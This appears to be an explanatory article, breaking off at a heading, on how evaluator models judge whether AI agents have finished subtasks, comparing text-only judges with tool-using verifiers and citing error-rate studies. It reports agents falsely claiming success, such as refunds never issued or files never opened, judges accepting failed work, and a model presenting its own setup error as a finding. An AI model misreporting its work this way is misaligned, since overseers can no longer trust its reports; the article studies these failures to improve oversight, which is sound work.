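# How an evaluator model decides whether an agent has finished a subtask: checking with tools versus judging by appearance

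## What does an evaluator do in a multi-step agent pipeline?

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses an action, such as searching the web, editing a file or running code. Software carries out the action and returns the result to the model, which then chooses the next one. *Work Agents* (Xu, Du and colleagues, 2026) divides the agent into the model and the *harness*, the surrounding software that assembles the model's input, runs the tools, keeps the memory and handles errors. Many agent systems break a long assignment into *subtasks*, each with its own goal and test of completion, and work through them with one agent or several. Such a system is a *pipeline*.

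Each subtask ends with a decision about whether the work is finished. The agent that did the work can decide this itself, but it may stop too early. VentureBeat described a coding agent that stopped although several pieces of the code had never compiled, and nobody noticed for days. Many pipelines therefore use a second language model, the *evaluator*, to decide. Its decision, called the *verdict*, is to accept the work, reject it, or send it back for more work.

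### From one subtask to the next

Suppose an agent is given a research question adapted from the VeriGUI Team's *VeriWeb* (2025), a benchmark of long web searches: of all the films that earned over $1 billion, which had the highest return on its budget, what is the highest award it won, and which city hosted the ceremony? A planner, usually another language model, splits the question into three subtasks: find the film, find the award and find the city. For the first, the agent runs some searches, opens a few pages and writes down a title with the film's earnings and budget. The record of its actions, tool calls and results is the *trajectory*. The evaluator receives the subtask's goal, the agent's answer and often some or all of the trajectory. The agent doesn't search for the award until the evaluator has decided whether the first subtask is finished.

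The next step depends on the system. *Verification-Aware Planning for Multi-Agent Systems* (Xu, Mitra and colleagues, 2025) describes a pipeline called VeriMAP. Under its rules, if the film in our example passes, a coordinating program stores the title and starts the search for the award. If the film fails, the agent tries again with access to its earlier results, up to three attempts by default. If they all fail, the planner reviews the record of those attempts and writes a new plan, and work restarts from the beginning of that plan. After five such rounds by default, VeriMAP returns a failure report.

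A restart can throw away good work. *Autonomous Event-Driven Multi-Agent Orchestration for Enterprise AI at Scale* (Dhanyamraju, Raghav and Lee, 2026) describes a less drastic scheme from the software company SAP. After each agent's response, a model chooses CONTINUE, RETRY (with an amended message to the agent) or INTERRUPT, which means that the plan has to change. If the agents already in the plan are sufficient, the system edits the plan and keeps the completed steps. Otherwise, it searches for new agents.

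The pipeline also needs a rule for giving up. *HTN-Orchestrate* (2026), a framework for coordinating several agents, ends a run when a verifier has confirmed a complete answer or when no distinct route to new evidence remains. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, has a `/goal` command that uses an evaluator to return "met", "not yet met" or "impossible" after each turn, and either "met" or "impossible" ends the loop. Anthropic's *Define outcomes* documents a grading loop that gives the agent three iterations by default and at most twenty, and stops at the cap even if the work still fails the grader's check. A pipeline can therefore stop without its work having been accepted, and someone who sees only the final document cannot tell whether it was.

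The evaluator usually gives a reason for its verdict, which the agent can use on its next attempt. The evaluator in *EvoMAS* (Xu, Ke and colleagues, 2026) also gives a confidence level.

### Why a subtask is harder to judge than a final answer

A benchmark normally grades the final answer after a run by comparing it with a reference answer prepared beforehand. Pipelines seldom have reference answers for their subtasks. *VeriWeb* is an exception. Each of its subtasks has a fixed answer, but this required human experts to carry out all 302 tasks, which average 4.3 subtasks each. Preparing answers this way isn't feasible for live work, because anyone who already knew a subtask's answer would have no reason to run it.

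An evaluator may be much less accurate without a reference answer. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023), GPT-4 graded pairs of answers to ten maths questions, seeing each pair in both orders. It called a wrong answer correct in 14 of 20 trials without a reference answer and in 3 of 20 with one. GPT-4 could solve one of the elementary problems when asked separately, but was misled by the wrong answer it was grading. Error rates from 20 trials of a 2023 model are not a reliable guide to those of current models.

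The completion test can also be vague. "Find the film's highest award" doesn't specify whether a jury prize at a festival outranks an Academy Award for visual effects. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* recommends tasks on which two experts would independently reach the same verdict, and warns that vague criteria lead to inconsistent verdicts. In *Outcomes*, Nowicki and Bhat (2026) compare a vague criterion with a specific one for a business brief about electric car charging stations. A grader told to check that the brief covers demand charges (the fees that a utility bases on peak power use) can skim the text, find a paragraph on the subject and approve it. The grader has to find the number if it is told to confirm a figure in dollars per kilowatt or a share of operating cost.

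In VeriMAP, the planner writes checks for each subtask before the work starts. Some are short Python programs, and others are English instructions for the evaluator. A subtask passes only if it passes every check. The share of checks that can be programs depends on the kind of work. Xu and colleagues counted an average of 14.15 Python checks and 2.41 English ones per task on a set of hard programming problems, compared with 0.25 and 7.36 on MultiHopRAG, a set of questions that require combining several articles. The film question resembles those in MultiHopRAG. A planner that does not know the right film can require a single title, earnings above $1 billion and a stated budget, but a wrong film can meet all three requirements.

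A correct result can also fail its subtask. Xu and colleagues give the example of an agent that extracts sections from a document and returns plain text when the next agent expects a structured data format. The text is accurate, but the next agent cannot use it. Unlike a grader of final answers, a subtask evaluator therefore has to know what the rest of the plan needs.

Later steps build on whatever the evaluator accepts. Sung, Kim and Zhang (2025), in *VeriLA*, show this with a school arithmetic problem. Janet's ducks lay 16 eggs a day; she eats three, bakes with four and sells the rest at $2 each. The first agent subtracts 3 from 16 and returns 5 instead of 13. The second subtraction and the multiplication, which should have given $18, then both return empty results. An empty result is easy to notice, but in the film pipeline a wrong title leads to an award and a city that are correct for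 the wrong film, so an evaluator that looks only at the second or third subtask would find no error.

### Two kinds of evaluator

Some evaluators decide from the material they receive and cannot gather more. These are *text-only judges*. You, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge*, write such a judge as a single mapping:

ŷ = J(x, C)

Here x is the work under evaluation, C is the context that comes with it, and ŷ is the verdict. The context may include the task description, a list of criteria, a reference answer or part of the trajectory. The judge has no evidence beyond x and C. For example, a prompt for text-only judges in *AJ-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for evaluators, requires the judge to rely only on the task description and the trajectory, and to answer PASS or FAIL.

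A *tool-using evaluator* can search, open files, query systems or run code before it decides. You and colleagues describe the process as a cycle:

aₜ ~ π(· | sₜ)

oₜ = Ω(aₜ)

sₜ₊₁ = u(sₜ, aₜ, oₜ)

ŷ = g(sₙ)

The starting state s₀ holds the work and any initial context. In each round t, the evaluator uses its policy π to choose an action aₜ, and a source Ω, such as a search engine or a file system, produces an observation oₜ. The rule u adds the action and the observation to the state. After n rounds, g turns the final state into a verdict. On the film subtask, the first action might open the page that the agent cited for the budget, and the observation might be twice the budget in the agent's notes. The evaluator would then recompute the return, look up the runner-up and reject the answer, giving a reason. A text-only judge with the same notes could miss the error, because it would see only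 a title, two figures and a correct division.

The policy can be as simple as a fixed sequence of checks, as long as the verdict uses the results. Repeating the same overall score several times and taking a vote does not meet the definition. The survey's term, Agent-as-a-Judge, is broader than "tool-using evaluator" because it also covers panels of models that examine one another's reasoning without opening any page or file. A tool-using evaluator must get at least one observation from outside the supplied material.

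Such observations can supply two kinds of missing information. The first is facts, such as the film's true budget, which may be neither in C nor in what the model learned in training. The second is the *environment state*, the actual condition of the files, databases or applications that the agent worked on. In an example from Anthropic's guide, an agent ends its transcript by saying that it has booked a flight, but the evaluator needs to establish whether the reservation exists in the database. In *Work Agents*, Xu and colleagues list the state of the workspace as an input to verification, separate from the record of actions. A text-only judge sees only the parts of that state that appear in the record.

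An evaluator can sometimes tell from the conversation alone whether a subtask is finished. The evaluator behind `/goal` in Claude Code runs no commands and reads no files, and Anthropic advises users to choose conditions that the agent's output can demonstrate, such as a passing test suite. The agent runs the tests, and the evaluator reads the result in the conversation. This takes little compute and is often adequate, but the agent under evaluation decides which evidence the evaluator sees.

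Text-only judges came first. Researchers had graded open-ended text with human raters, who are slow and expensive, or with formulas that compare it with a reference text and miss much of the meaning. In June 2023 Zheng and colleagues proposed "LLM-as-a-judge" to replace the raters and found that GPT-4 agreed with human preferences more than 80% of the time, about as often as people agreed with each other. Their judges predicted which chat answer people would prefer, not whether a task was complete. In *Agent-as-a-Judge* (October 2024), Zhuge, Zhao and colleagues used an agent to judge whether coding agents had completed their tasks. The evaluator could inspect the files the coding agents had produced, and it matched the consensus of human experts about 90% of the time, compared with 70% for a language model as judge. By 2025 research pipelines such as VeriLA and VeriMAP had a verifier for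 every subtask, and in May 2026 Nowicki and Bhat demonstrated a tool-using grader as a feature of Anthropic's commercial platform.

### Counting the mistakes

An evaluator can accept work that has failed or reject work that is correct. The *false acceptance rate* is the share of failed work that it accepts, and the *false rejection rate* is the share of correct work that it rejects. Many papers report precision and recall instead. If "positive" means success, *precision* is the share of accepted work that is correct, and *recall* is the share of correct work that the evaluator accepts, or one minus the false rejection rate. F1 combines them into one number, their harmonic mean:

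F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The table applies these measures to two invented evaluators. Both judge the same 100 subtasks, of which 60 are correct and 40 have failed.

| | Evaluator A | Evaluator B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct work accepted | 56 | 42 |
| Correct work rejected | 4 | 18 |
| Failed work accepted | 24 | 3 |
| Failed work rejected | 16 | 37 |
| False acceptance rate | 24/40 = 60% | 3/40 = 7.5% |
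| False rejection rate | 4/60 = 6.7% | 18/60 = 30% |
| Precision | 56/80 = 70% | 42/45 = 93.3% |
| Recall | 56/60 = 93.3% | 42/60 = 70% |
| F1 | 0.80 | 0.80 |

Evaluators A and B have equal F1 scores but would behave very differently in a pipeline. Evaluator A lets 24 faulty results through to the next step, eight times as many as B. Evaluator B sends the agent back 18 times when the work was already right, which takes time and money and each time gives the agent a chance to replace a good answer with a bad one. F1 doesn't reflect this difference because it weighs the two errors equally and leaves out correct rejections (16 for A, 37 for B).

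Precision and F1 also depend on the quality of the agent. Suppose a better agent gets 90 of the 100 subtasks right, and evaluator A's two error rates stay the same. The evaluator now accepts 84 correct results and 6 failed ones. Its precision rises from 70% to 93.3% and its F1 from 0.80 to 0.93, although it still accepts 60% of failed results. Scores from benchmarks with different shares of failed work are therefore hard to compare unless the error rates are also reported. Papers also differ in which outcome they call positive. Some count a detected failure as the positive case, so their precision and recall describe the rejections. An evaluator may also *abstain*, returning no verdict because the evidence is insufficient, and abstentions should be counted separately.

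All of these measures require knowing which work was correct. *Gaia2* (2026), a benchmark for agents, tested its verifier against 450 trajectories that people had labelled. Such labels also contain errors. When three experts checked the coding agents' output for Zhuge and colleagues, pairs of them disagreed on roughly 10% to 30% of the verdicts, partly because they interpreted ambiguous requirements differently. The experts spent an estimated 58 hours on that first round and another 28.5 debating their verdicts to reach a consensus.

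## What does a judge go by when it can only read the output?

A text-only judge reads the material it receives and writes a continuation of it, usually a few sentences of reasoning and then a verdict. In the notation of Andrade, Cha and colleagues (2025), in *Let’s Think in Two Steps*, slightly simplified:

yᵢ ~ P(yᵢ | y₁ … yᵢ₋₁, q, τ, C)

r = h(y₁ … yₙ)

Here q is the task, τ is the trajectory and C is any other context. The model writes its output y one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each token depends on everything before it. A simple rule h then turns the finished text into a verdict r, for instance by looking for the word "SUCCESS".

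These formulas don't separate evidence from presentation. In the film example, both the budget figure and the confident sentence around it can change the verdict. A *surface cue* is a feature, such as length, format or tone, that can be present whether or not the work is correct. Surface cues can be useful because careful work often looks careful, but they mislead a judge when wrong work looks careful too.

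### Length, formatting, citations and tone

Yin, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Can Debias Itself*, measured how often a judge picks the correct answer from a pair when the wrong one looks more impressive. For the citation, tone and formatting tests, they had a language model rewrite both answers. In the citation test, the wrong answer cited invented studies and institutions. In the tone test, the wrong answer used the wording "definitively established" for its claim, while the correct one used "it is possible that". In the formatting test, the wrong solution to a maths problem had step headers and typeset equations, while the correct one was plain text. The length test used an existing set of maths problems. Each test had 500 pairs.

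| Cue favouring the wrong answer | Claude Opus 4.6 | gpt-oss-120b | Gemma 4 26B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 94.0% | 95.0% | 76.4% |
| Formatting | 97.6% | 95.2% | 91.2% |
| Confident tone | 99.0% | 92.4% | 92.8% |
| Invented citations | 78.8% | 71.2% | 51.0% |

The percentages are shares of correct choices, and guessing would give 50%. Some errors would have occurred without any cue, because some questions are hard. But the tone and citation tests drew on the same collection of questions, and Claude Opus 4.6 was wrong about 1% of the time on one and 21% on the other. Question difficulty is unlikely to explain that gap.

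A judge can discount a confident tone just by reading, but it cannot look up a citation, and this is only part of the problem. When Yin and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4.6 to review its own verdicts for bias, it typically recognised that the citation was fake and the claim false, but still called the verdict unbiased. The review corrected 28 of its 106 errors, while warning the judge about citations before it read the answers corrected 62.

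The effect of length varies between models. *Judging the Judges* (2026) tested five judges on pairs of responses in which one was a longer version of the other. Two Gemini models and a Llama model preferred the longer version, with bias scores of +0.24 to +0.44, while Claude leaned towards the shorter one (−0.12) and GPT-4o was nearly neutral (−0.04). When the researchers had cut off the shorter response partway through, all five judges chose the complete one in 88% to 100% of cases. Length bias is therefore worth measuring in the particular judge that a pipeline uses.

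A judge's stated reasons are a poor guide to what influenced its verdict. *The Silent Judge* (2025) labelled the two responses in each pair, then swapped the labels. Judges favoured responses labelled as written in 2025 over those labelled 1950, and responses attributed to an expert over those attributed to an unknown author. On a set of creative writing, swapping the labels "human" and "LLM" shifted GPT-4o's verdicts by 16% and Gemini's by 22%. The judges never mentioned the labels in their explanations, and instead cited clarity, fluency or completeness.

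In all these experiments, the judge compares two answers. A pipeline's evaluator usually sees one output and has to accept or reject it, so the effects may differ in size there.

### The agent's statement that it has finished

An evaluator in a pipeline also reads the agent's own report on its work, which is some evidence of whether the work succeeded. *CodeActionBench* (2026), a benchmark for agents that control robots, recorded 75 attempts by each of three agent configurations. The agents claimed success in 15.0%, 34.2% and 26.8% of their failed attempts, so an evaluator that believed every report would accept those failures. It would reject few successful attempts, because the agents reported 88% to 98% of their successes.

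Agents in other settings make false claims more often. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) examined simulated customer service, where an agent changes bookings or issues refunds and software compares the final database with the required one. Of 1,730 failed runs, 616 ended with the agent claiming success. For example, an agent might tell a customer it has refunded $686 when the database shows no refund. Agents made such false claims in 45% to 47% of failed airline and retail runs, but in 3% of failed telecom support runs, where the simulated customer could also check the state of the system.

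Advani then gave 295 of these trajectories to five judge models under several prompts and measured their AUROC, the probability that a judge rates a random false claim of success as more likely to have failed than a random genuine success. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect judgment gives 1. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the best result, 0.640. Prompts that asked for a checklist or a step-by-step reading did not beat that score, and neither did the two reasoning models among the judges, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini.

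Advani attributes the errors to confident closing language. On a scale from 0 to 1, three of the judges gave trajectories with such language completion scores 0.27 to 0.36 higher than trajectories in which the agent admitted failure. This gap overstates the bias, because an admission of failure is good evidence of failure and should lower the score. Deleting the closing message is a cleaner test, and it raised the AUROC of four judges by 0.004 to 0.076 and lowered that of the fifth by 0.022. The agent's claim therefore explains some of the judges' errors, but they still did poorly without it. All five judges are models from 2025 or earlier.

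### Agreement bias

Andrade and colleagues describe a broader tendency, which they call *agreement bias*, for a judge to favour the information in its context and so approve whatever the agent did. They had multimodal models, which read images as well as text, judge more than 1,200 trajectories from two benchmarks, VisualWebArena (910 web-browsing tasks) and OSWorld (369 tasks in web and desktop applications). Each judge saw the full sequence of screenshots and actions and answered "success", "partial success" or "failure". The researchers counted partial success as failure and compared the verdicts with those of scripts that had privileged information about the task and the environment.

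In one example, a user asks for the least expensive opaque case for an iPhone X. The agent types "iPhone X phone case" into the search box, adds a result to the cart and stops. It never sorts by price or opens the product's details. The judge calls the task fully accomplished and praises the agent for finding the least expensive opaque case.

The table converts the VisualWebArena results into the two error rates from the previous section. The first two columns are for judges that reasoned step by step, and the next two are for the researchers' proposed remedy.

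| Judge | False acceptance | False rejection | False acceptance, with remedy | False rejection, with remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 50% | 10% | 35% | 20% |
| GPT-4o | 46% | 15% | 27% | 26% |
| Gemini 2.5 | 46% | 11% | 23% | 25% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 46% | 18% | 32% | 26% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 46% | 18% | 36% | 26% |
| OpenAI o1 (shopping tasks only) | 34% | 23% | 26% | 26% |
| Gemini 2.5 with extended reasoning | 35% | 16% | 17% | 27% |

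Without the remedy, the five judges that did not use extended reasoning accepted about half of the failed work. The usual ways of improving a model's answers helped little. In a further comparison on VisualWebArena, asking for step-by-step reasoning lowered the false acceptance rate from 48% to 46%, and adding a majority vote over several answers brought it back to 48%. Evaluation criteria written for the specific task lowered it to 41%, but the judge then rejected 22% of correct work. Extended reasoning was more effective, particularly on OSWorld, where it cut the false acceptance rate from 43% to 26%.

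According to the researchers, the judges have learned what success requires but do not retrieve that knowledge while evaluating the trajectory. A model asked in general how to complete the phone case task lists filtering the results and sorting them by price, but it often justifies the actions of an agent that did neither.

Their remedy, *Self-Grounded Verification*, has two steps. The judge first sees only the task and whatever is needed to understand it, such as an initial screenshot, and writes down what success would normally involve. It then reads the trajectory alongside these notes before deciding. In the example, the judge now rejects the work and tells the agent to sort by price. When the researchers asked for the notes and the verdict in one step, the model fitted its notes to the trajectory and judged less well. This supports their explanation but does not prove it.

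The remedy lowered false acceptances by 8 to 23 percentage points and raised false rejections by 3 to 14. *Balanced accuracy*, the average of the shares of correct and failed work that a judge classifies correctly, rose by only 1 to 4.5 points. Much of the change therefore came from judges becoming stricter, not from their getting better at telling good work from bad. The true gain may be larger, since some of the scripts used to score the judges are too lenient. For example, if an agent buys the first item in a list without comparing prices and it happens to be the cheapest, a script can pass the agent, and a judge that objects to the missing price check is then marked wrong.

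Andrade and colleagues also used the judges to give agents feedback during a run. On VisualWebArena, the agent completed 46% of tasks without a judge, 46% with an ordinary judge and 50% with the two-step judge. In a robot task, the agent succeeded in 16% of runs with the ordinary judge and 32% with the two-step judge, but each figure comes from 50 runs, so the difference is eight runs.

Newer models also accept failures. *SkillTV-Bench* (Han, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) tested three judges on 203 trajectories from fields such as finance, robotics and software engineering. The published scores imply that Claude Sonnet 4.6 accepted about 79% of the failed trajectories and Gemini 3.1 Pro about 68%, while each rejected fewer than 15% of the successful ones. GPT-5.2 accepted roughly half of the failures and rejected roughly half of the successes, which is no better than guessing.

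### Preference for a model's own work

Many pipelines use the same model as agent and evaluator, so the model might favour its own output. Agreement bias is a separate problem. Using a different evaluator model would not remove it, because Andrade and colleagues' judges also approved work by unrelated systems, including a small model specialised in operating screens.

*The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) isolates self-preference in judging answers to medical questions by comparing how a model ranks its own answer with how outside judges rank the same answer. Every judge ranked its own answer higher than the outside judges did. Judges favoured answers from other models in their own family by about the same amount, so replacing the evaluator with another model from the same family is unlikely to help. Hiding the models' names did not help either, and the bias was slightly smaller when judges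 could see which model had written each answer.

*Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 models and, according to Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026), found that advanced capability does not reduce a judge's preference for its own output and can worsen it. In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), the bias varied by model and by type of criterion. One small Gemma model overrated itself by nearly 11 points on a set of health conversations, while Llama models showed no strong preference for their own output. The bias was comparatively low on criteria about following instructions, which are easier to verify.

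Some of the measured self-preference may come from incompetence. A model often cannot grade the questions it answers wrongly, so it may accept its own wrong answer just as it would accept anyone else's. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) corrects for this with a baseline from models of similar ability. On a set of maths problems, the correction removed almost 99% of the apparent self-preference on average. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, a statistically significant preference remained in seven of eleven models. Self-preference therefore exists, but studies without such a baseline probably exaggerate it.

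A model can also overlook faults in its own work without favouritism. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, November 2026) reports that six models attempted tasks from the daily work of the research group Epoch AI, and none met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), from an earlier round of the same project, describes a pilot experiment in which GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was testing such a small token budget that 22% of the runs returned no answer, then presented these failures as a key finding about the models. If GPT-6 Astra had also judged whether this subtask was finished, it might well have accepted the mistake.

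### Misread evidence and missing evidence

A text-only judge can be wrong because it misreads the evidence or because the text lacks the decisive evidence. One way to tell which is to ask whether a careful person could have reached the right verdict from the same text.

The citation experiment contains clear cases of misreading, since the judge recognised that the claim was false and still kept its verdict. Advani's customer service study also suggests that judges misread what they are given. Adding the full task specification to the standard prompt raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's AUROC from 0.576 to 0.632 and GPT-4o's from 0.488 to 0.529, and left Llama 3.3 almost unchanged. Even with the exact requirements and the record of the agent's tool calls, the judges did little better than guess. The text did contain signs of failure, because a simple classifier trained on the words in labelled trajectories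 scored about 0.83 on unseen tasks. However, the classifier had learned vocabulary specific to its subject, and its score fell to 0.70 or lower when Advani trained it on airline tasks and tested it on retail ones, or the reverse.

Advani's second test is harder to interpret because every trajectory in it was a failure. The test used AppWorld, a benchmark of tasks in personal apps such as email and shopping, and measured whether judges could separate agents that claimed success from agents that admitted failure. The best judge had an AUROC of only 0.54, but a perfect judge of completion would have rated both groups as failed.

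The film subtask illustrates missing evidence. Suppose that two agents each return a title, earnings, a budget and a correct division, but one has copied the wrong budget. Unless the judge remembers the figure from its training, it has no way to tell the two answers apart. If it accepts a share *a* of such answers, it accepts that share of the wrong ones and rejects the remaining share of the right ones:

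false acceptance rate + false rejection rate = a + (1 − a) = 1

A stricter prompt or longer reasoning can change *a*, but the sum stays at 1. To reduce the sum, the evaluator needs new evidence, which someone or something has to fetch.

Many errors combine the two causes. In the phone case example, the trajectory did not show whether the case was the cheapest, but it showed that the agent had never compared prices. The judge should have sent the work back for that reason alone.

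A judge needs tools only when the evidence is missing from the output. If it misreads evidence that is there, it needs to be replaced with a model that reads more accurately, or given prompts such as the warning about citations and the two-step method. Tools may not help with misreading. When Han and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 tools and direct access to the files, its balanced accuracy rose only from 0.560 to 0.568.

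### When reading is enough

A text-only judge needs only one model call, which took about four seconds in Advani's study. Its evaluations are also easy to repeat because the input is fixed. Researchers can store the input and run it again or give it to another judge, and any difference in the results comes from the judge. With a tool-using evaluator, a web page or database may have changed since the last run.

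For many subtasks, the text contains everything the judge needs. A judge can tell from a summary whether it covers the required points, or from a reply whether it answers the customer's question. You et al. consider fixed-context judging well suited to open-ended responses, but less suited to trajectories or to reports whose claims depend on outside sources.

Even when the judge can only read, ordinary software can sometimes collect evidence for it beforehand. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) studies agents that claim to have read files they never opened. Its judge, Claude Opus 4.8, has no tools, but it receives the agent's report and a software record of which files' contents had reached the agent, so it only has to compare the two. The judge in *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (2026), a benchmark of whether agents stay within their users'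 permission, is told to prefer concrete evidence, such as a tool call, to the agent's own claims. If the agent says an option was the cheapest, the judge checks this against the true state of the environment when the benchmark supplies it. This works only if the designers know in advance which facts the judge will need.

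## How does a tool-using evaluator reach a verdict?

A tool-using evaluator has to choose what to check, collect the evidence and decide when it has enough. EvoMAS is a good pipeline for following these decisions because Xu and colleagues published the evaluator's prompt along with the rest of the design.

### One cycle in EvoMAS

EvoMAS worked on a question from GAIA, a benchmark of multi-step tasks for AI assistants: how long would the runner Eliud Kipchoge take to cover the shortest distance between the Earth and the Moon at his marathon pace? The planner splits this into three subtasks: find the pace, find the distance and compute the time. It gives each subtask a status (pending, completed or failed) and makes the first pending one the *active subtask*.

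Agents from a fixed pool of up to seven then carry out the active subtask. The pool includes an agent that answers from the model's own knowledge, a web searcher, and an agent that picks the most frequent of several answers. A trained network called the Workflow Adapter reads the state of the task and selects agents for up to three layers, each passing its output to the next. Xu and colleagues trained this network on whether the final answer was right, and used the evaluator's verdicts as a training signal only in a separate experiment.

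When the agents have finished, the evaluator assesses their work and the updater records the result. In simplified notation:

e = Evaluator(T, s, ξ)

s′ = μ(T, s, G, ξ, e)

Here T is the overall task, s is the task state before this step, G is the set of agents and the connections between them, ξ is the record of what they produced, and e is the evaluator's assessment. The updater μ, which is ordinary code rather than a model, writes a new state s′ that holds the overall goal, the active subtask, the results of completed subtasks and the evaluator's feedback.

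If the evaluator accepts the pace, the planner marks that subtask complete and makes the distance the active subtask. If the evaluator rejects it, the planner can keep the subtask active and attach the evaluator's feedback. After repeated failures, the planner can add, remove or reorder subtasks. The verdict also affects which agents work next, because the Workflow Adapter chooses them using a compact version of the new state. Those agents then receive the full version.

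The cycle repeats until the task is complete, the Workflow Adapter selects an "Early-exit" agent, or the run reaches its maximum number of stages.

### What the evaluator receives and returns

The evaluator's prompt contains the overall task, the active subtask and the outcome of the agents' work. The evaluator has three tools. `deep_researcher_tool` searches the web to verify facts, `deep_analyzer_tool` works through the reasoning step by step, and `final_judge_answer_tool` submits the verdict. None of them is for running code, although that is the most common kind of tool in other evaluators. You et al. found code execution in 17 of 34 tool-using judges and web search in 13. EvoMAS mostly answers research questions, for which web search is more useful than running code.

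The prompt also sets these rules:

- Evaluate only the active subtask, not the overall task.
- Use the tools when a claim needs fact-checking or the reasoning needs validation.
- Give partly correct but incomplete work a reward of 0, with constructive feedback.
- Give work that sufficiently solves the subtask a reward of 1.

The evaluator gives the agents 0 if they report Kipchoge's finishing time but don't do the division that converts it to a pace. If they report the correct pace, they get 1, even though most of the question is still open. Judging only the active subtask keeps the evaluator from rejecting good work because later steps remain. However, the prompt doesn't list those steps, so the evaluator has to infer from the overall task what they will need, such as a pace in particular units.

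In the formal description of EvoMAS, the evaluator returns one of three verdicts (success, fail or refine), a confidence score between 0 and 1, and written feedback. The implemented evaluator returns only the feedback and a reward of 0 or 1. Xu and colleagues treat a reward of 1 as success and a reward of 0 as either fail or refine, depending on the feedback. The prompt does not ask for a confidence score, so a developer who wanted to send low-confidence verdicts to a person would have to add one.

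One way to get such a score comes from Han, Buntine and Shareghi (2025), in *VerifiAgent*, an evaluator for answers to reasoning problems. It ends its check with the word "Correct" or "Incorrect", and the score is

V = P(w) / [P(w₁) + … + P(w₅)]

where P(w) is the probability that the model assigned to the word it chose, and w₁ to w₅ are the five likeliest words at that point. If "Correct" had a probability of 0.72 and the five likeliest words added up to 0.90, the score would be 0.8. This measures how strongly the model preferred one verdict. It doesn't measure how much evidence the model had gathered, so a model that checked nothing could still score close to 1.

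### Who decides whether to call a tool

In EvoMAS, the prompt encourages the evaluator's model to use the tools, but the model may submit a verdict without using them. It then acts as a text-only judge for that subtask.

Suppose the subtask asks for the pace of Kipchoge's official record, and the agents give the pace of his 2019 run in Vienna, which was faster but did not count as a record. A web search would expose the mistake, but the evaluator will search only if it judges that the claim needs checking. A precise, confidently stated figure may not raise any doubt, so surface cues can mislead even an evaluator with tools into accepting the answer without gathering evidence.

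A developer can take this decision away from the model. In *Agent-as-a-Verifier* (2026), a fixed program runs the evaluation in stages: extracting the agent's claims, working out what must be true for the task to be complete, running the checks and reviewing the evidence. Language models fill six roles within these stages. They may still do their part badly, but they cannot skip a stage because the answer looks right.

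Many other arrangements fall between these two. You et al. sort tool-using judges into four patterns by what prompts a tool call: fixed rules, weak evidence, the results of earlier calls, or a decision to probe the environment.

### Four ways to choose a check

*Auto-Eval Judge* (Bhonsle, Dutta and colleagues, 2025) uses fixed rules to choose the evaluator's tools. The system turns the task into a list of yes-or-no questions and searches the agent's log for passages that answer each one. A model then labels each question by type, and the label determines where the question goes. A factual question, which needs knowledge from outside the log, goes to agents that can search the web. A coding question goes to agents that can write and run code, and a reasoning question goes to a single model call without tools.

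Under such rules, a convincing answer doesn't stop the evaluator from searching, but if a question is mislabeled, the evaluator uses the wrong tools. Even when the label is right, the evidence may be poor. The system sometimes took a passage from the agent's plan as proof that the agent had carried out the action.

Weak evidence is the trigger in OpenReward, which compares two long answers to a question, for instance about medicine. At each step the model either calls a tool or names the better answer, up to a maximum number of calls. Hu, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *OpenReward*, trained it with the reward

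R = R_verdict + sign(R_verdict) · λ · R_tool

R_verdict is positive when the model picks the better answer, R_tool rewards suitable tool choices, and λ sets the weight of R_tool. The sign term is 1 after a correct verdict and 0 otherwise, so a well-chosen search adds no reward if the verdict is wrong. The training is meant to discourage needless searches, but the model still has to detect when it lacks the information to judge.

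SAURON, an evaluator from Scale AI, uses the result of each query to determine the next. *Evidence-First Agentic Verification* (Sanayei, Dumitru and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a user asks a personal-assistant agent to track February spending and update a savings report. After a run of 51 recorded events, the agent replies only that it has updated the report. One of the task's 30 criteria is that the Amazon total in the report matches the account data.

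SAURON first runs a broad query to locate the relevant entries, then a narrow one that returns a saved total of $1,147. It then searches the trajectory for the account data the agent retrieved and finds $1,832.48. The amounts don't match, so the criterion fails. Another criterion requires the agent to have consulted the user's Chase account before reporting the total. SAURON has already found that lookup, so it only needs to find the reporting event and check which came first. A limit on the size of each result keeps most of the trajectory out of the model's input.

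The evaluators described so far mainly look things up. An evaluator can also act on the environment to produce evidence that nobody has recorded, which is active probing. VAGEN, by Cui, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Reward Modeling*, does this for agents that operate a computer or phone through its screen. It works in three stages, from cheap to expensive:

1. It reads the final screenshot and a summary of the agent's actions. The summary leaves out the agent's plans, which may contain mistakes.
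2. If these do not settle the matter, it opens earlier screenshots.
3. If the evidence is still insufficient, it runs shell commands or Python code, or operates the applications itself.

To buy a book, an agent has to search for the title, place the order and pay, whereas VAGEN can check the purchase by opening the order page. On a set of desktop tasks with Claude Sonnet 4.5 in both roles, the agent needed 28.5 steps on average and the evaluator 17.4. The agent succeeded in 55.9% of tasks, and the evaluator gave the right verdict in 83.1%. Cui and colleagues take this as evidence that checking is easier than doing. The step counts are better evidence for this than the success rates, because an evaluator can guess correctly between two verdicts, while an agent is unlikely to complete a desktop task by chance.

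An evaluator that clicks through an application can change the state it is meant to check, for example by saving an unsaved file or closing a dialog box. Cui and colleagues therefore restrict VAGEN to read-only actions when they run it several times on the same machine.

The four patterns overlap. Auto-Eval Judge follows fixed rules but widens its search of the log when the passages it has found don't settle a question. You et al. list VerifiAgent under fixed rules because its tools depend on the type of reasoning, but Han et al. describe a model that picks its own tools and continues until it has enough information.

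### From findings to a verdict

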